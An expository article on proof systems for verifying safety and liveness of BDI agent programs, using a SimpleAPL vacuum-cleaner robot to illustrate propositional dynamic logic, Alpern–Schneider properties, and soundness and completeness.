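# Sound and complete logics for proving safety and liveness of autonomous agent programs

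## What is an agent program, and how does it run?

An agent program specifies how a software agent chooses plans based on its current beliefs and goals. The programmer provides initial beliefs, goals, a description of every action the agent can take, and rules for adopting plans. An interpreter then runs the agent, choosing plans without outside direction and carrying them out one step at a time. Since the early 2000s, logicians have been building proof systems that can show, before the agent runs, that it will never do a particular bad thing or that it will eventually do a particular good one. The theorems hold for small languages with exact definitions, and their usefulness depends on those definitions, so we start with a program short enough to run by hand.

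Most agent programming languages follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which is inspired by the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of the role of intentions in practical reasoning. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) made the engineering case for the model with the example of air traffic management. A system that sequences arriving aircraft cannot observe the whole wind field at once, so it has to store information about its surroundings, called its beliefs. It also has objectives, or desires, such as landing one flight at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while keeping the runway as busy as possible. It may not be able to achieve all of these together.

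Agents use intentions because they have limited time to decide what to do. An air-traffic system that recomputes the best course of action after every change in the wind may still be computing when the planes arrive, while one that always finishes its chosen plan, as an ordinary program does, may keep following it after the weather has made it unworkable. As a compromise, Rao and Georgeff store the chosen course as an intention and have the system reconsider it only occasionally. Their system, OASIS, ran up to seventy or eighty agents at a time, and in 1995 it was being tested at Sydney airport with live radar data. BDI programming never became mainstream, though, and Logan finds in *An Agent Programming Manifesto* that its applications remain few and specialised.

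Mental terms mean less in this literature than they do in ordinary speech. For example, saying that an agent "believes" its battery is full means only that the word *battery* is in a certain set.

### A vacuum cleaner in SimpleAPL

Hindriks, De Boer and colleagues described the BDI language 3APL in *Agent Programming in 3APL*. *A Logic of Agent Programs* (Alechina, Dastani and colleagues, 2007) uses SimpleAPL, a fragment of 3APL small enough to prove theorems about. In SimpleAPL, beliefs and goals are propositions without variables, and agents send no messages and have no rules for rewriting their own plans.

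The usual example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which Logan (2013), in the teaching slides *Multi-Agent Programming*, adapts from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. The robot has two rooms to clean. Vacuuming one room flattens its battery, and the charging station is in room 2. Here is the program that Alechina, Dastani and colleagues use in *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs*, with labels added to the rules:

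```
Beliefs:  room1, battery
Goals:    clean1, clean2

BeliefUpdates:
  {room1}           moveR   {-room1, room2}
  {room2}           moveL   {-room2, room1}
  {room1, battery}  suck    {clean1, -battery}
  {room2, battery}  suck    {clean2, -battery}
  {-battery}        charge  {battery}

PG rules:
  r1: clean1 <- battery  | if room1 then {suck} else {moveL; suck}
  r2: clean2 <- battery  | if room2 then {suck} else {moveR; suck}
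  r3:        <- -battery | if room2 then {charge} else {moveR; charge}
```

Each line under BeliefUpdates describes an action, with its precondition on the left and its postcondition on the right. A minus sign means "not". There are five descriptions but only four actions, because the effect of *suck* depends on the room. When an action has several descriptions, their preconditions must exclude one another so that its effect is never ambiguous. The two for *suck* do so only because no run of this program puts the agent in both rooms at once. The description of *charge* does not mention room 2, where the charging station is. The agent reaches the station because the plan in r3 takes it there, but the action descriptions would let it recharge anywhere, and any proof about this program includes the same simplification.

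The lines under PG rules are planning goal rules, which have the form "goal, if belief, then plan". Under r1, an agent may adopt a plan for cleaning room 1 if it has the goal *clean1* and believes its battery is charged. Since r3 has no goal part, a flat battery is enough to trigger it.

### Configurations and transition rules

At any moment the agent holds a belief base σ, which is a set of propositions; a goal base γ, a set of propositions or negated propositions; and a plan base Π, the set of plans it has adopted and not yet finished. Each entry in Π has the form *r : π*, where π is what remains of the plan and *r* is the rule that produced it. The triple ⟨σ, γ, Π⟩ is the agent's configuration. The vacuum cleaner starts in

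⟨{room1, battery}, {clean1, clean2}, ∅⟩

with no plans at all, since in SimpleAPL plans come only from rules. The rules themselves, the set Λ, never change during a run and so are not part of the configuration.

The belief base contains only positive facts, yet r3 tests for *-battery*. SimpleAPL therefore makes the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from the belief base as false. In symbols, σ ⊨ p when p ∈ σ, and σ ⊨ −p when p ∉ σ. This makes every belief test a simple lookup, but it also means the agent cannot be unsure of anything. At the start *clean2* is not in σ, so the agent believes that room 2 is dirty, and the program cannot express that the agent has not looked yet.

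The operational semantics is a list of transition rules that fix which configuration can follow which. The versions below come from Alechina, Dastani and colleagues (2010), in *Reasoning about agent deliberation*. In each one, the conditions above the line must hold for the step below it to be possible. Adopting a plan with the planning goal rule rᵢ = κᵢ <- βᵢ | πᵢ works like this:

```
  κᵢ ∈ γ      σ ⊨ βᵢ      Π has no entry from rᵢ
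  ──────────────────────────────────────────────
  ⟨σ, γ, Π⟩  →  ⟨σ, γ, Π ∪ {rᵢ : πᵢ}⟩
```

If the agent has the goal κᵢ and its beliefs satisfy βᵢ, it may add the plan πᵢ to its plan base. If the rule has no goal part, the goal condition does not apply. The last condition above the line stops the agent from adopting a second copy of a plan while the first is still under way. The agent's beliefs and goals do not change.

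A successful action α at the head of a plan α;π changes all three components:

```
  rᵢ : α;π ∈ Π      σ ⊨ precⱼ(α)      Tⱼ(α, σ) = σ′
  ───────────────────────────────────────────────────
  ⟨σ, γ, Π⟩  →  ⟨σ′, γ′, (Π \ {rᵢ : α;π}) ∪ {rᵢ : π}⟩
```

One of the preconditions of α has to hold. The function Tⱼ then updates the beliefs, adding the positive facts in the matching postcondition and deleting the negated ones:

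Tⱼ(α, σ) = (σ ∪ {p : p ∈ postⱼ(α)}) \ {p : −p ∈ postⱼ(α)}.

(As bracketed, the published formula would never remove a belief from the base, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.) The new goal base γ′ is γ without the goals that σ′ satisfies, and the plan loses its first action. An entry whose plan is empty is removed from Π. Further rules handle *if* and *while* by testing the condition against the current beliefs and putting the appropriate branch into the plan base.

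That is enough to run the program. The table shows one run, in which the agent finishes each plan before it adopts another.

| Step | What happens | Beliefs σ | Goals γ | Plans Π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | room1, battery | clean1, clean2 | none |
| 1 | adopt the plan of r1 | room1, battery | clean1, clean2 | r1: if room1 then suck else (moveL; suck) |
| 2 | test room1: true | room1, battery | clean1, clean2 | r1: suck |
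| 3 | suck | room1, clean1 | clean2 | none |
| 4 | adopt the plan of r3 | room1, clean1 | clean2 | r3: if room2 then charge else (moveR; charge) |
| 5 | test room2: false | room1, clean1 | clean2 | r3: moveR; charge |
| 6 | moveR | room2, clean1 | clean2 | r3: charge |
| 7 | charge | room2, clean1, battery | clean2 | none |
| 8 | adopt the plan of r2 | room2, clean1, battery | clean2 | r2: if room2 then suck else (moveR; suck) |
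| 9 | test room2: true | room2, clean1, battery | clean2 | r2: suck |
| 10 | suck | room2, clean1, clean2 | none | none |

Both rooms are now clean, but the battery is flat again, so r3 applies and the agent recharges. After that, no rule applies and the agent stops.

At step 3 the goal *clean1* vanishes in the same transition that cleans the room. A goal in SimpleAPL describes a situation the agent wants to bring about, so it is dropped once the agent believes the situation holds. If *clean1* stayed in the goal base, r1 would become applicable again after every recharge, and the agent could go on cleaning room 1 forever. Dropping goals one at a time also means that they need not all be true together. An agent can want to have breakfast at home and to be at work, and achieve one before the other. The drawback is that achieved goals do not come back, because no transition rule adds a goal.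 If the vacuum cleaner had started with a flat battery and the goal *battery*, its first recharge would have removed that goal for good, even though the next *suck* would flatten the battery again.

### When two plans overlap

No action failed in that run, and as long as the vacuum cleaner finishes one plan before adopting the next, none can. Suppose instead that it adopts the plans of r1 and r2 at the outset and evaluates both *if* tests while it is still in room 1. Its plan base is then

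{r1: suck, r2: moveR; suck}.

If it now vacuums, it cleans room 1 as before. But the transition rules equally allow it to execute the *moveR* of r2 first and the *suck* of r1 after that. By then it is in room 2, so the plan it adopted for cleaning room 1 cleans room 2, and flattens the battery. The *suck* left over from r2 has no charge to run on. For this case there is a transition rule for failed actions:

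```
  rᵢ : α;π ∈ Π      σ ⊭ precⱼ(α) for every j
  ──────────────────────────────────────────
  ⟨σ, γ, Π⟩  →  ⟨σ, γ, Π \ {rᵢ : α;π}⟩
```

If no precondition of α holds, the attempt fails, which removes the whole plan and changes nothing else. This is the only way an action can fail, because Alechina and colleagues assume that the agent's beliefs are correct and that an action whose precondition holds always has its stated effect. A *suck*, for example, cannot leave dirt on the carpet. They note that one could relax these assumptions by adding the state of the environment to the models.

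The theorem-proving chapter by Alechina and colleagues has no rule for failed actions, so a plan whose next action is impossible waits, and the agent can get stuck. For example, the agent may start with the same plan base but clean room 1 first. With its battery flat, it adopts the plan of r3 and evaluates that test in room 1 too, which gives {r2: moveR; suck, r3: moveR; charge}. Then the *moveR* of r2 takes it to room 2. Neither plan can now advance, because the rest of r2 is *suck*, which needs a charged battery, and r3 begins with *moveR*, which needs the agent to be in room 1. The agent cannot adopt fresh copies, because both rules still have entries in the plan base, and r1 no longer has a goal to serve. The robot therefore stays next to the charging station without ever charging. With the rule for failed actions, it discards the stale plan of r3, adopts a new one, finds that it is already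 in room 2, and charges.

So the same program text can lead to clean floors or to a stuck robot. The text fixes which steps are possible, and the interpreter chooses among them in a loop called the deliberation cycle. In Rao and Georgeff's version, the interpreter reads in new events, generates options, adds some of them to the intentions, executes an action if one is due, and then drops any desires and intentions that have been achieved or have become impossible. SimpleAPL has a simpler cycle of applying planning goal rules and executing steps of plans. The deliberation strategy is the policy that determines when to adopt a plan and which plan to advance next. For example, a strategy may finish each plan before starting another, or mix steps from several plans.

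Some languages build the strategy into their semantics, while many platforms let the developer adjust it. Dastani, De Boer and colleagues went further in *Programming Agent Deliberation* and specified a separate language for programming the deliberation cycle. Alechina and colleagues point out in the paper on deliberation that a program may be capable in principle of achieving a goal but, under a particular strategy, never execute the actions that would achieve it. A claim about what an agent program will do must therefore either specify the strategy or hold for every strategy.

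### Propositional dynamic logic

The SimpleAPL logics use propositional dynamic logic (PDL) to describe runs and prove things about them. PDL grew out of work by Vaughan Pratt in 1976, and Michael Fischer and Richard Ladner put it into its propositional form in 1979. It has formulas, which are true or false in a state, and program expressions, which lead from one state to another. For agents, the basic formulas are *Bp*, "the agent believes p", and *Gp*, "the agent has the goal p". The basic programs are the agent's actions.

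| Expression | Reading | Vacuum-cleaner example |
|---|---|---|
| α;β (sequence) | do α, then β | moveR; suck |
| α ∪ β (choice) | do α or do β | moveR ∪ suck |
| α* (repetition) | do α any finite number of times, perhaps none | (moveR; moveL)* |
| φ? (test) | carry on if φ is true; otherwise there is no run | (B battery)? |
| [ρ]ψ | every terminating run of ρ ends in a state where ψ is true | [suck]¬B battery |
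| ⟨ρ⟩ψ | some run of ρ ends in a state where ψ is true | ⟨moveR; suck⟩B clean2 |

Both formulas at the bottom of the table are true in the vacuum cleaner's starting state. But changing the brackets can change whether a formula is true. In the same state, ⟨moveR ∪ suck⟩B clean1 is true because the agent might vacuum, while [moveR ∪ suck]B clean1 is false because it might move to room 2 instead.

A box formula, written with square brackets, never establishes on its own that the program can run. When the battery is flat, *suck* has no runs, so it is vacuously true that every run ends with room 2 clean, and also that every run ends with room 2 dirty. [suck]B clean2 is therefore true, while ⟨suck⟩B clean2 is false.

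The ordinary constructs of programming are combinations of these few. The plan in r1 becomes

((B room1)?; suck) ∪ ((¬B room1)?; moveL; suck),

a choice in which the tests leave only one branch open in any given state. A loop that charges while the battery is flat becomes ((¬B battery)?; charge)*; (B battery)?. PDL also absorbs an older notation for program correctness, the Hoare triple {φ} a {ψ}, which means that if φ holds before a, then ψ holds after it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic* explains, the triple corresponds to the formula φ → [a]ψ.

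In the SimpleAPL logic that Alechina and colleagues use for theorem proving, a state is a pair ⟨σ, γ⟩ of beliefs and goals, without the plan base. The program expression between a formula's brackets describes what the agent still has to do, and ψ describes the agent's beliefs and goals when the run ends.

### Agent logics without agent programs

Logics of belief and intention predate this work. In 1990, Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* set out the conditions under which an agent can drop its goals, and offered its principles as specifications for artificial agents. In the following years, Rao and Georgeff developed a family of BDI logics in which an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions each correspond to a set of possible worlds, and each world is a branching tree of futures. Extra axioms describe how firmly an agent holds its intentions. A "blindly committed"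 agent refuses any change of belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments, while a "single-minded" one lets its beliefs change and gives up commitments accordingly.

It is hard to apply this to the vacuum cleaner. Its belief base σ is a set of words and contains no possible worlds. In Rao and Georgeff's logics, an agent that believes p and believes that p implies q also believes q, but σ cannot contain an implication. It is also unclear which kind of commitment the vacuum cleaner has when it drops a plan after one impossible action, because the axioms do not specify which part of the configuration is an "intention". A theorem about all agents that satisfy the axioms can be applied to a given program only after someone has shown that the program satisfies them.

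Rao and Georgeff wrote that theory and implementation had proceeded "in parallel with little or no connection between them". Their 1995 paper partly connected the two. The interpreter loop described above is faithful to their theory, but it assumes beliefs closed under logical consequence, and they concede that the proof procedures it needs are not computable. The systems they could build kept a list of current facts, a library of plans and some stacks of half-executed plans. The paper explains how these correspond to beliefs, desires and intentions, but it doesn't prove that the axioms still hold after this simplification.

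de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, still described the relation between agent logics and practice as unclear, and they had a diagnosis. A goal in the logics is a "goal-to-be", a state of affairs to bring about. In the programming languages of the time it was a "goal-to-do", a sequence of actions, and so hardly different from a plan. The goal operator of the logics had nothing in the program to refer to. Their remedy was a new language, GOAL, with goals of the logicians' kind and a formal semantics that ties the programming language to the logic used for proofs. Without such a tie, they argued, nothing ensures that a statement proved in the logic is about the agent.

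SimpleAPL takes the same approach. Alechina and colleagues argue that if an agent only looks facts up in a database, its logic should not treat its beliefs as closed under classical consequence. In their logic, *B clean1* is true when *clean1* is in the belief base, and *G clean1* is true when it is in the goal base. To check whether *[suck]B clean1* holds in a state, one applies the description of *suck* to the beliefs in that state and sees whether the resulting beliefs include *clean1*.

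## What do safety and liveness mean for an agent?

The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner may want to know that it will never get stuck and that it will eventually clean both rooms. Computer scientists call a guarantee that something never happens a safety property, and a guarantee that something eventually happens a liveness property. Neither word has its everyday meaning. For example, "the robot never enters room 2" is a safety property even if room 2 is harmless. Papers on SimpleAPL use both words differently, so a reader who sees "we proved liveness" in one can easily think the result is stronger than it is.

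*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the distinction between safety and liveness for programs in which several processes run at once. In its main example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. One safety property is that the first process never adds a message to a full buffer and the second never takes one from an empty buffer. For an ordinary program, Lamport's example of safety is partial correctness, which means that if the program starts with the correct input, it cannot stop without having produced the correct output. The example of liveness is termination, which means that the program eventually stops.

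In 1967, Robert Floyd showed how to prove partial correctness and termination. Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that he had to generalise these two properties because few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to terminate. Many agents aren't supposed to terminate either.

### Properties of traces

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes "something bad" and "something good" precise enough for a theorem by treating an execution as an infinite sequence of states, or trace. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. For an agent program, we can take the states to be configurations ⟨σ, γ, Π⟩. The vacuum cleaner's run in the previous section is then a trace that eventually repeats one configuration forever, with both rooms clean, the battery charged and no plans.

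A property is a set of traces, and a program has the property if all of its traces are in the set. Each trace, taken alone, therefore either satisfies or violates the property.

P is a **safety property** if every violation shows at some finite point. In symbols, where t is a trace, x is a finite sequence of states and u is an infinite one:

for every t ∉ P, some finite beginning x of t is such that xu ∉ P for every u.

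P is a **liveness property** if no finite beginning rules it out:

for every x, there is some u such that xu ∈ P.

"The robot never enters room 2" is a safety property because a trace that violates it does so at a particular step, and no later step can undo the violation. Alpern and Schneider also count freedom from deadlock as a safety property. The robot that got stuck beside its charging station in the previous section violated deadlock freedom at the step where neither of its plans could advance.

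"Room 2 is eventually clean" is a liveness property because any finite sequence of states in which the room stays dirty has some continuation u in which it becomes clean. This u can be any sequence of states, including one that the program could never produce. The claim is therefore still a liveness property for the stuck robot, even though anyone who has read the program can see that the robot will never clean room 2. Someone who only watched the robot could not be sure of this after any finite time, which is why run-time monitors can catch violations of safety but not of liveness.

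Adding a deadline to a liveness property turns it into a safety property. For example, "Room 2 is clean within twenty steps" is a safety property because a trace in which the room is still dirty after twenty steps has already violated it.

### Splitting a property in two

Some claims are neither safety nor liveness properties. Suppose the owner wants the robot to clean room 1 before it enters room 2. The robot can fail by entering room 2 too early, which an observer could detect immediately, or by staying in room 1 forever without vacuuming, which an observer could not confirm at any point in the run. The claim combines a safety property, that the robot does not enter room 2 while room 1 is dirty, with a liveness property, that room 1 is eventually clean.

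Alpern and Schneider proved that every property splits in this way. Their proof uses topology, where safety properties are the closed sets of traces and liveness properties are the dense ones, but the argument can also be given directly. Let C(P), the closure of P, contain every trace whose finite beginnings all have some continuation in P. C(P) is the smallest safety property that includes P. Let L contain all traces that are in P and all traces that are outside C(P). Any trace that is in both C(P) and L must be in P, so

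P = C(P) ∩ L.

L is a liveness property because every finite sequence x has a continuation in L. If x has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, no trace beginning with x is in C(P), so every continuation of x is in L.

Dividing properties into safety and liveness is useful because the two need different kinds of proof. A safety proof rests on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. A liveness proof needs a well-foundedness argument, which usually means finding a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot decrease forever. The theorem alone doesn't justify the division, because Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, as long as there are at least two states, and nobody organises proofs around that result.

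A program is totally correct if it terminates (a liveness property) and its result is correct whenever it does (partial correctness, a safety property). For the vacuum cleaner, we assume the non-interleaved strategy, under which the agent finishes each plan before adopting another, and we say that the robot has stopped when it has no plans and no rule applies. Total correctness then means that the robot eventually stops and that it never stops while a room is dirty.

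- **Partial correctness.** The invariant is that every dirty room is still a goal. This is true at the start, and every step preserves it, because the agent drops a cleaning goal only when the room is clean and no action makes a clean room dirty. Now suppose the robot has no plans and a room is dirty. If the battery is charged, r1 or r2 applies; if it is flat, r3 applies. So the robot has not stopped.
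- **Termination.** Take twice the number of remaining goals, and add 1 if the battery is flat. At the start this gives 4. A cleaning plan removes one goal and flattens the battery, which lowers the total by 1, and recharging also lowers it by 1. No plan contains a loop, and each action can be executed when its turn comes, so every plan finishes. The robot therefore stops after exactly four plans.

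The invariant holds under any strategy because it concerns single actions, whichever plan they came from. The termination argument needs the non-interleaved strategy; otherwise the robot can get stuck, as it did in the previous section.

### The same words in dynamic logic

Alechina and colleagues use "safety" and "liveness" for two forms of PDL formula. Let φ describe the agent's initial beliefs and goals, let ψ describe the beliefs and goals of interest, and let ξ(Λ) be the program expression that stands for the execution of the whole agent program. In their theorem-proving chapter, Alechina and colleagues give the general forms as

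φ → [ξ(Λ)]ψ  for safety, and

φ → ⟨ξ(Λ)⟩ψ  for liveness.

The paper on deliberation has the same two forms. For the vacuum cleaner under the non-interleaved strategy, ξ(Λ) is vac⁺, where *vac* means "choose an applicable rule and carry out its plan to the end" and the plus sign means "one or more times". A run of ξ(Λ) is therefore a completed run, meaning that it is finite and starts and ends with an empty plan base, though rules may still be applicable when it ends.

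The box form expresses partial correctness and is the Hoare triple {φ} ξ(Λ) {ψ} written in PDL. It is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because a trace that violates it does so at an identifiable moment, when the agent finishes its last current plan and ψ is false. The property is narrow because ψ has to hold only at the moments when the agent finishes its last current plan.

The diamond form is not a liveness property. It means that some completed run ends in a state where ψ is true, whatever the other runs do, which makes it a possibility property. To see how far this is from liveness, add a rule to the vacuum cleaner that lets it patrol while its battery is charged:

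```
  r4:  <- battery | if room1 then {moveR} else {moveL}
```

The robot can clean both rooms as before, so ⟨ξ(Λ)⟩(B clean1 ∧ B clean2) is true in the starting state. But whenever it has a charged battery and no plan, it can now choose r4. If it chooses r4 every time, it goes back and forth between two dirty rooms forever. "Both rooms are eventually clean" is false of that trace, so it is false of the program.

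The same example shows that the diamond form isn't a property of traces. Suppose there were a set P of traces such that, for every program, the diamond formula is true exactly when all of the program's traces are in P. The formula is true of the program with rules r1 to r4, so all of its traces are in P, including the one in which the robot patrols forever. Deleting r1, r2 and r3 leaves only that trace, so the formula should be true of the smaller program too. But the smaller program never cleans anything, so the formula is false of it. Therefore no such P exists, and the theorem about splitting properties does not apply to the diamond form.

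Lamport (1998) notes in *Proving Possibility Properties* that linear-time temporal logic, whose formulas are true or false of single traces, cannot express that something is always possible. He later commented on the paper that "It's not interesting to know that a system might produce the correct answer." His example is a cash machine. Someone without an account could withdraw money if a medium-sized meteorite hit the machine, but the customer wants to receive the money after pressing the right buttons.

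### What the box form leaves out

Even where the box form has the right name, it can be much weaker than it appears. Consider an agent whose only rule is

```
  clean1 <- battery | while battery do
                        {if room1 then {moveR} else {moveL}}
```

Only *suck* flattens the battery, and the robot never executes it, so the loop never ends. The program therefore has no completed runs, which makes [ξ(Λ)]ψ vacuously true for every ψ, even "the robot is not in room 2", although the robot enters room 2 on every other move.

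A program whose plans all finish can also pass through a state that the box form misses. Suppose that, with the original three rules, the owner never wants the robot to be in room 2 with a flat battery while that room is still dirty. In the run traced in the previous section, this is exactly the robot's situation after it moves to room 2 and before it charges. No completed run ends there, under either order of cleaning, so

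[vac⁺]¬(B room2 ∧ ¬B battery ∧ ¬B clean2)

is true. For a vacuum cleaner this hardly matters, but the formula would be just as true if the state in the middle of the plan were a collision. In the paper on deliberation, Alechina and colleagues describe their aim as verifying what holds "in all states (or in some state) reachable" by a path that corresponds to the execution of the program. A reader could take this to include every state along the way, but the formulas cover only the states at the ends of the paths.

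Asserting both forms together, which that paper abbreviates as ⟨[ρ]⟩ψ, still doesn't give a real guarantee, because it rules out the case in which there are no completed runs but not endless runs. For example, a robot with only r1 and the looping rule above has one completed run, in which it vacuums room 1 and is left with a flat battery and no applicable rule. So ⟨[ξ(Λ)]⟩B clean1 is true, even though the robot may choose the looping plan at the start and never clean anything.

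A box formula can also be false of an agent that always achieves its goals, because completed runs include those that end early. [vac⁺](B clean1 ∧ B clean2) is false for the original vacuum cleaner because one completed run ends after the first room. The paper on deliberation contains a slip of this kind. Alechina and colleagues consider an agent with the goals of breakfast and work, and use ⟨[ξ(Λ)]⟩ to express that it is guaranteed to achieve both under one of their strategies. But their ξ(Λ) also contains the run that ends after the agent eats breakfast but before it adopts the plan for getting to work, so the formula is false as printed, even if the agent always goes on to work.

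The theorem-proving chapter avoids this by counting plans. Its guarantee is [vac³](B clean1 ∧ B clean2), which is true because every run of exactly three plans leaves both rooms clean. Alechina and colleagues call it a safety property that the agent "is guaranteed to achieve its goal", although Lamport used "liveness" for a guarantee that something good will happen. The formula guarantees that the robot achieves its goal only when combined with the facts that every plan it adopts will finish and that some rule applies until the robot has finished three plans.

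### Saying the stronger things

Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, has operators for whole traces. □ψ is true of a trace if ψ is true in all of its states, and ◇ψ if ψ is true in at least one. The owner's two wishes become

□¬(B room2 ∧ ¬B battery ∧ ¬B clean2)  and  ◇(B clean1 ∧ B clean2),

and a program satisfies such a formula only if all of its traces do. Owicki and Lamport, in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, built a proof method for liveness on this logic. A proof that the patrolling robot eventually cleans would also need a fairness assumption, to exclude traces in which the interpreter neglects r1 and r2 forever.

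The stronger safety claims don't require a new logic. PDL can express them if we replace the program expression with one that covers every partial run. Write beg(ρ) for "carry out some beginning of ρ, perhaps none of it". It can be built up piece by piece, where α is an action or a test and ⊤? is the test that always succeeds and changes nothing:

```
  beg(α)        =  ⊤? ∪ α
  beg(ρ1; ρ2)   =  beg(ρ1) ∪ (ρ1; beg(ρ2))
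  beg(ρ1 ∪ ρ2)  =  beg(ρ1) ∪ beg(ρ2)
  beg(ρ*)       =  ρ*; beg(ρ)
```

For the plan *moveR; charge* this gives three possibilities: do nothing, move, or move and then charge. The formula [beg(vac⁺)]ψ requires ψ to be true after each of them, and at every other point of every plan. If ψ is the owner's prohibition, the formula is false, as it should be. It also detects a violation by the robot that loops forever, because every state on an endless run comes at the end of some finite beginning.

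Liveness is harder to express because every program expression in PDL stands for finite runs only. No expression inside the brackets covers the run on which the robot patrols forever. Combining box and diamond formulas can still express a guarantee with a known bound, as with the three plans above, but an unbounded "eventually" needs a logic with a temporal operator like ◇.

Alechina and colleagues had good reasons for choosing PDL, though. SimpleAPL plans translate directly into PDL expressions, their logics are decidable, and theorem provers for PDL already existed. Propositional linear-time temporal logic is also decidable, so decidability alone doesn't justify the choice, and the chapter mentions other work that checks temporal properties of similar languages. The box and diamond also suit questions about whether an agent achieves its goals, since it is natural to check this once the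 agent has finished its plans.

For a single plan run by itself, "liveness", the name these papers give the diamond, is accurate. SimpleAPL plans are deterministic, so a plan can run in only one way from a given state. "Some run ends in ψ" then means that the plan terminates with ψ true, which is total correctness. The name is misleading only when the interpreter can choose which rule to apply or which plan to advance.

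The diamond is also informative for whole programs. If ⟨ξ(Λ)⟩ψ is false, no sequence of choices leads to a completed run that ends in ψ, and the programmer has found a bug. If it is true, some sequence of choices does, which is useful to a developer who can adjust the deliberation strategy. Lamport similarly defends possibility proofs as a check that the mathematical model of a system is sensible.

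The table gives five claims about the vacuum cleaner in its starting state and under the non-interleaved strategy. "Stopped" again means the robot has no plans and no rule applies.

| Claim | Kind | Form | With r1–r3 | With r4 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is never in both rooms at once | safety | □¬(B room1 ∧ B room2) | true | true |
| No completed run ends in room 2 with the battery flat and the room dirty | partial correctness, a form of safety | [ξ(Λ)]¬(B room2 ∧ ¬B battery ∧ ¬B clean2) | true | true |
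| The robot can get both rooms clean | possibility | ⟨ξ(Λ)⟩(B clean1 ∧ B clean2) | true | true |
| Both rooms are eventually clean | liveness | ◇(B clean1 ∧ B clean2) | true | false |
| The robot eventually stops, and never stops with a room dirty | total correctness: safety and liveness | □(stopped → B clean1 ∧ B clean2) ∧ ◇stopped | true | false |

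## What does it mean for a logic of agent programs to be sound and complete?

A logic of agent programs has a proof system, which determines what one can derive, and a class of models, which determines what is true. The logic is sound if everything derivable is true in all the models, and complete if everything true in all the models is derivable. Both are facts about the logic, and they leave open whether the models resemble any robot. Three links connect a proof on paper to the behaviour of a machine:

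| Link | What it connects | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness and completeness | derivations and truth in the models | a theorem for each logic |
| Correspondence | runs in the models and runs of the operational semantics | a theorem for each deliberation strategy |
| Implementation | the operational semantics and the real interpreter, robot and rooms | testing, inspection and measurement |

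### Derivability, validity and soundness

A derivation is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A formula φ is derivable, written ⊢ φ, if some derivation ends in φ. Here is one for the vacuum cleaner:

```
1. B room1 ∧ B battery → [suck](B clean1 ∧ ¬B battery)
2. B clean1 ∧ ¬B battery → [charge](B clean1 ∧ B battery)
3. [suck](B clean1 ∧ ¬B battery) → [suck][charge](B clean1 ∧ B battery)
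4. B room1 ∧ B battery → [suck][charge](B clean1 ∧ B battery)
5. B room1 ∧ B battery → [suck; charge](B clean1 ∧ B battery)
```

Lines 1 and 2 are axioms from the descriptions of *suck* and *charge*. Line 3 follows from line 2 by a rule of PDL: if A → B is derivable, so is [α]A → [α]B. Line 4 combines lines 1 and 3, and line 5 uses the PDL axiom [α;β]A ↔ [α][β]A. A computer can check all this without using the meanings of the symbols.

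Validity depends on meaning. A formula φ is valid, written ⊨ φ, if it is true in every state of every model in the class. In the models of the theorem-proving chapter, each action's arrows connect states ⟨σ, γ⟩ as its description specifies.

To prove soundness, one checks that every axiom is valid and that every rule derives only valid formulas from valid formulas. It follows by induction that every derivable formula is valid. The rules need not preserve truth in a particular state, however. For example, PDL has a rule that derives [α]A from A. In the robot's starting state, *B room1* is true but [moveR]*B room1* is false. Anyone who added *B room1* as an axiom to record where the robot starts could derive that it stays in room 1 whatever it does. The starting situation therefore has to appear inside the formula, as the φ in φ → [ξ(Λ)]ψ.

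Alechina and colleagues describe their axioms as "clearly sound", but the frame axiom, which line 2 uses to conclude that room 1 stays clean during charging, needs a correction. By this axiom, if an action's precondition and some formula Φ are true before the action, then the postcondition and Φ are true after it, provided only that Φ contains no proposition from the postcondition. The formula ¬⟨charge⟩⊤, "charging is impossible", is a counterexample. It contains no proposition that *suck* changes, so by the axiom it should stay true after *suck*. But it is true while the battery is charged and becomes false when *suck* flattens the battery.

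Other axioms guarantee that *suck* is possible in room 1 with a charged battery and that *charge* is possible with a flat one. Together with the faulty instance, they yield ¬(B room1 ∧ B battery), which rules out the robot's starting state. Every formula φ → [ξ(Λ)]ψ about that state is then derivable, including one in which the robot ends up in both rooms at once. The fix is to allow beliefs and goals in Φ but no program expressions. The instances that Alechina and colleagues use for the vacuum cleaner already have this form, but the frame axioms in their paper on deliberation need the same restriction.

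### What completeness adds

If a logic is complete, every formula without a derivation has a counterexample: a model with a state in which the formula is false. Consider

B room1 → ⟨suck⟩B clean1.

The formula is not derivable, and the counterexample is a robot in room 1 with a flat battery. This shows the developer that the assumption *B battery* is missing, and adding it on the left makes the formula derivable. In an incomplete logic, the lack of a derivation might only mean that the axioms are too weak.

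Completeness is relative to a class of models. When the class shrinks, more formulas become valid, and the old axioms may not be enough to derive them. The axioms of PDL are complete for models in which an action can have any effect. Krister Segerberg proposed them in 1977 and found a flaw in his own completeness proof early in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rohit Parikh published the first correct proof later that year. Nakamura (2026), in *A Complete Propositional Dynamic Logic for Regular Expressions with Lookahead*, also credits Dov Gabbay with an independent proof. Nakamura's models are finite linear orders, on which a program can never go backwards, and the complete system for them also includes Löb's axiom, which fails in PDL generally.

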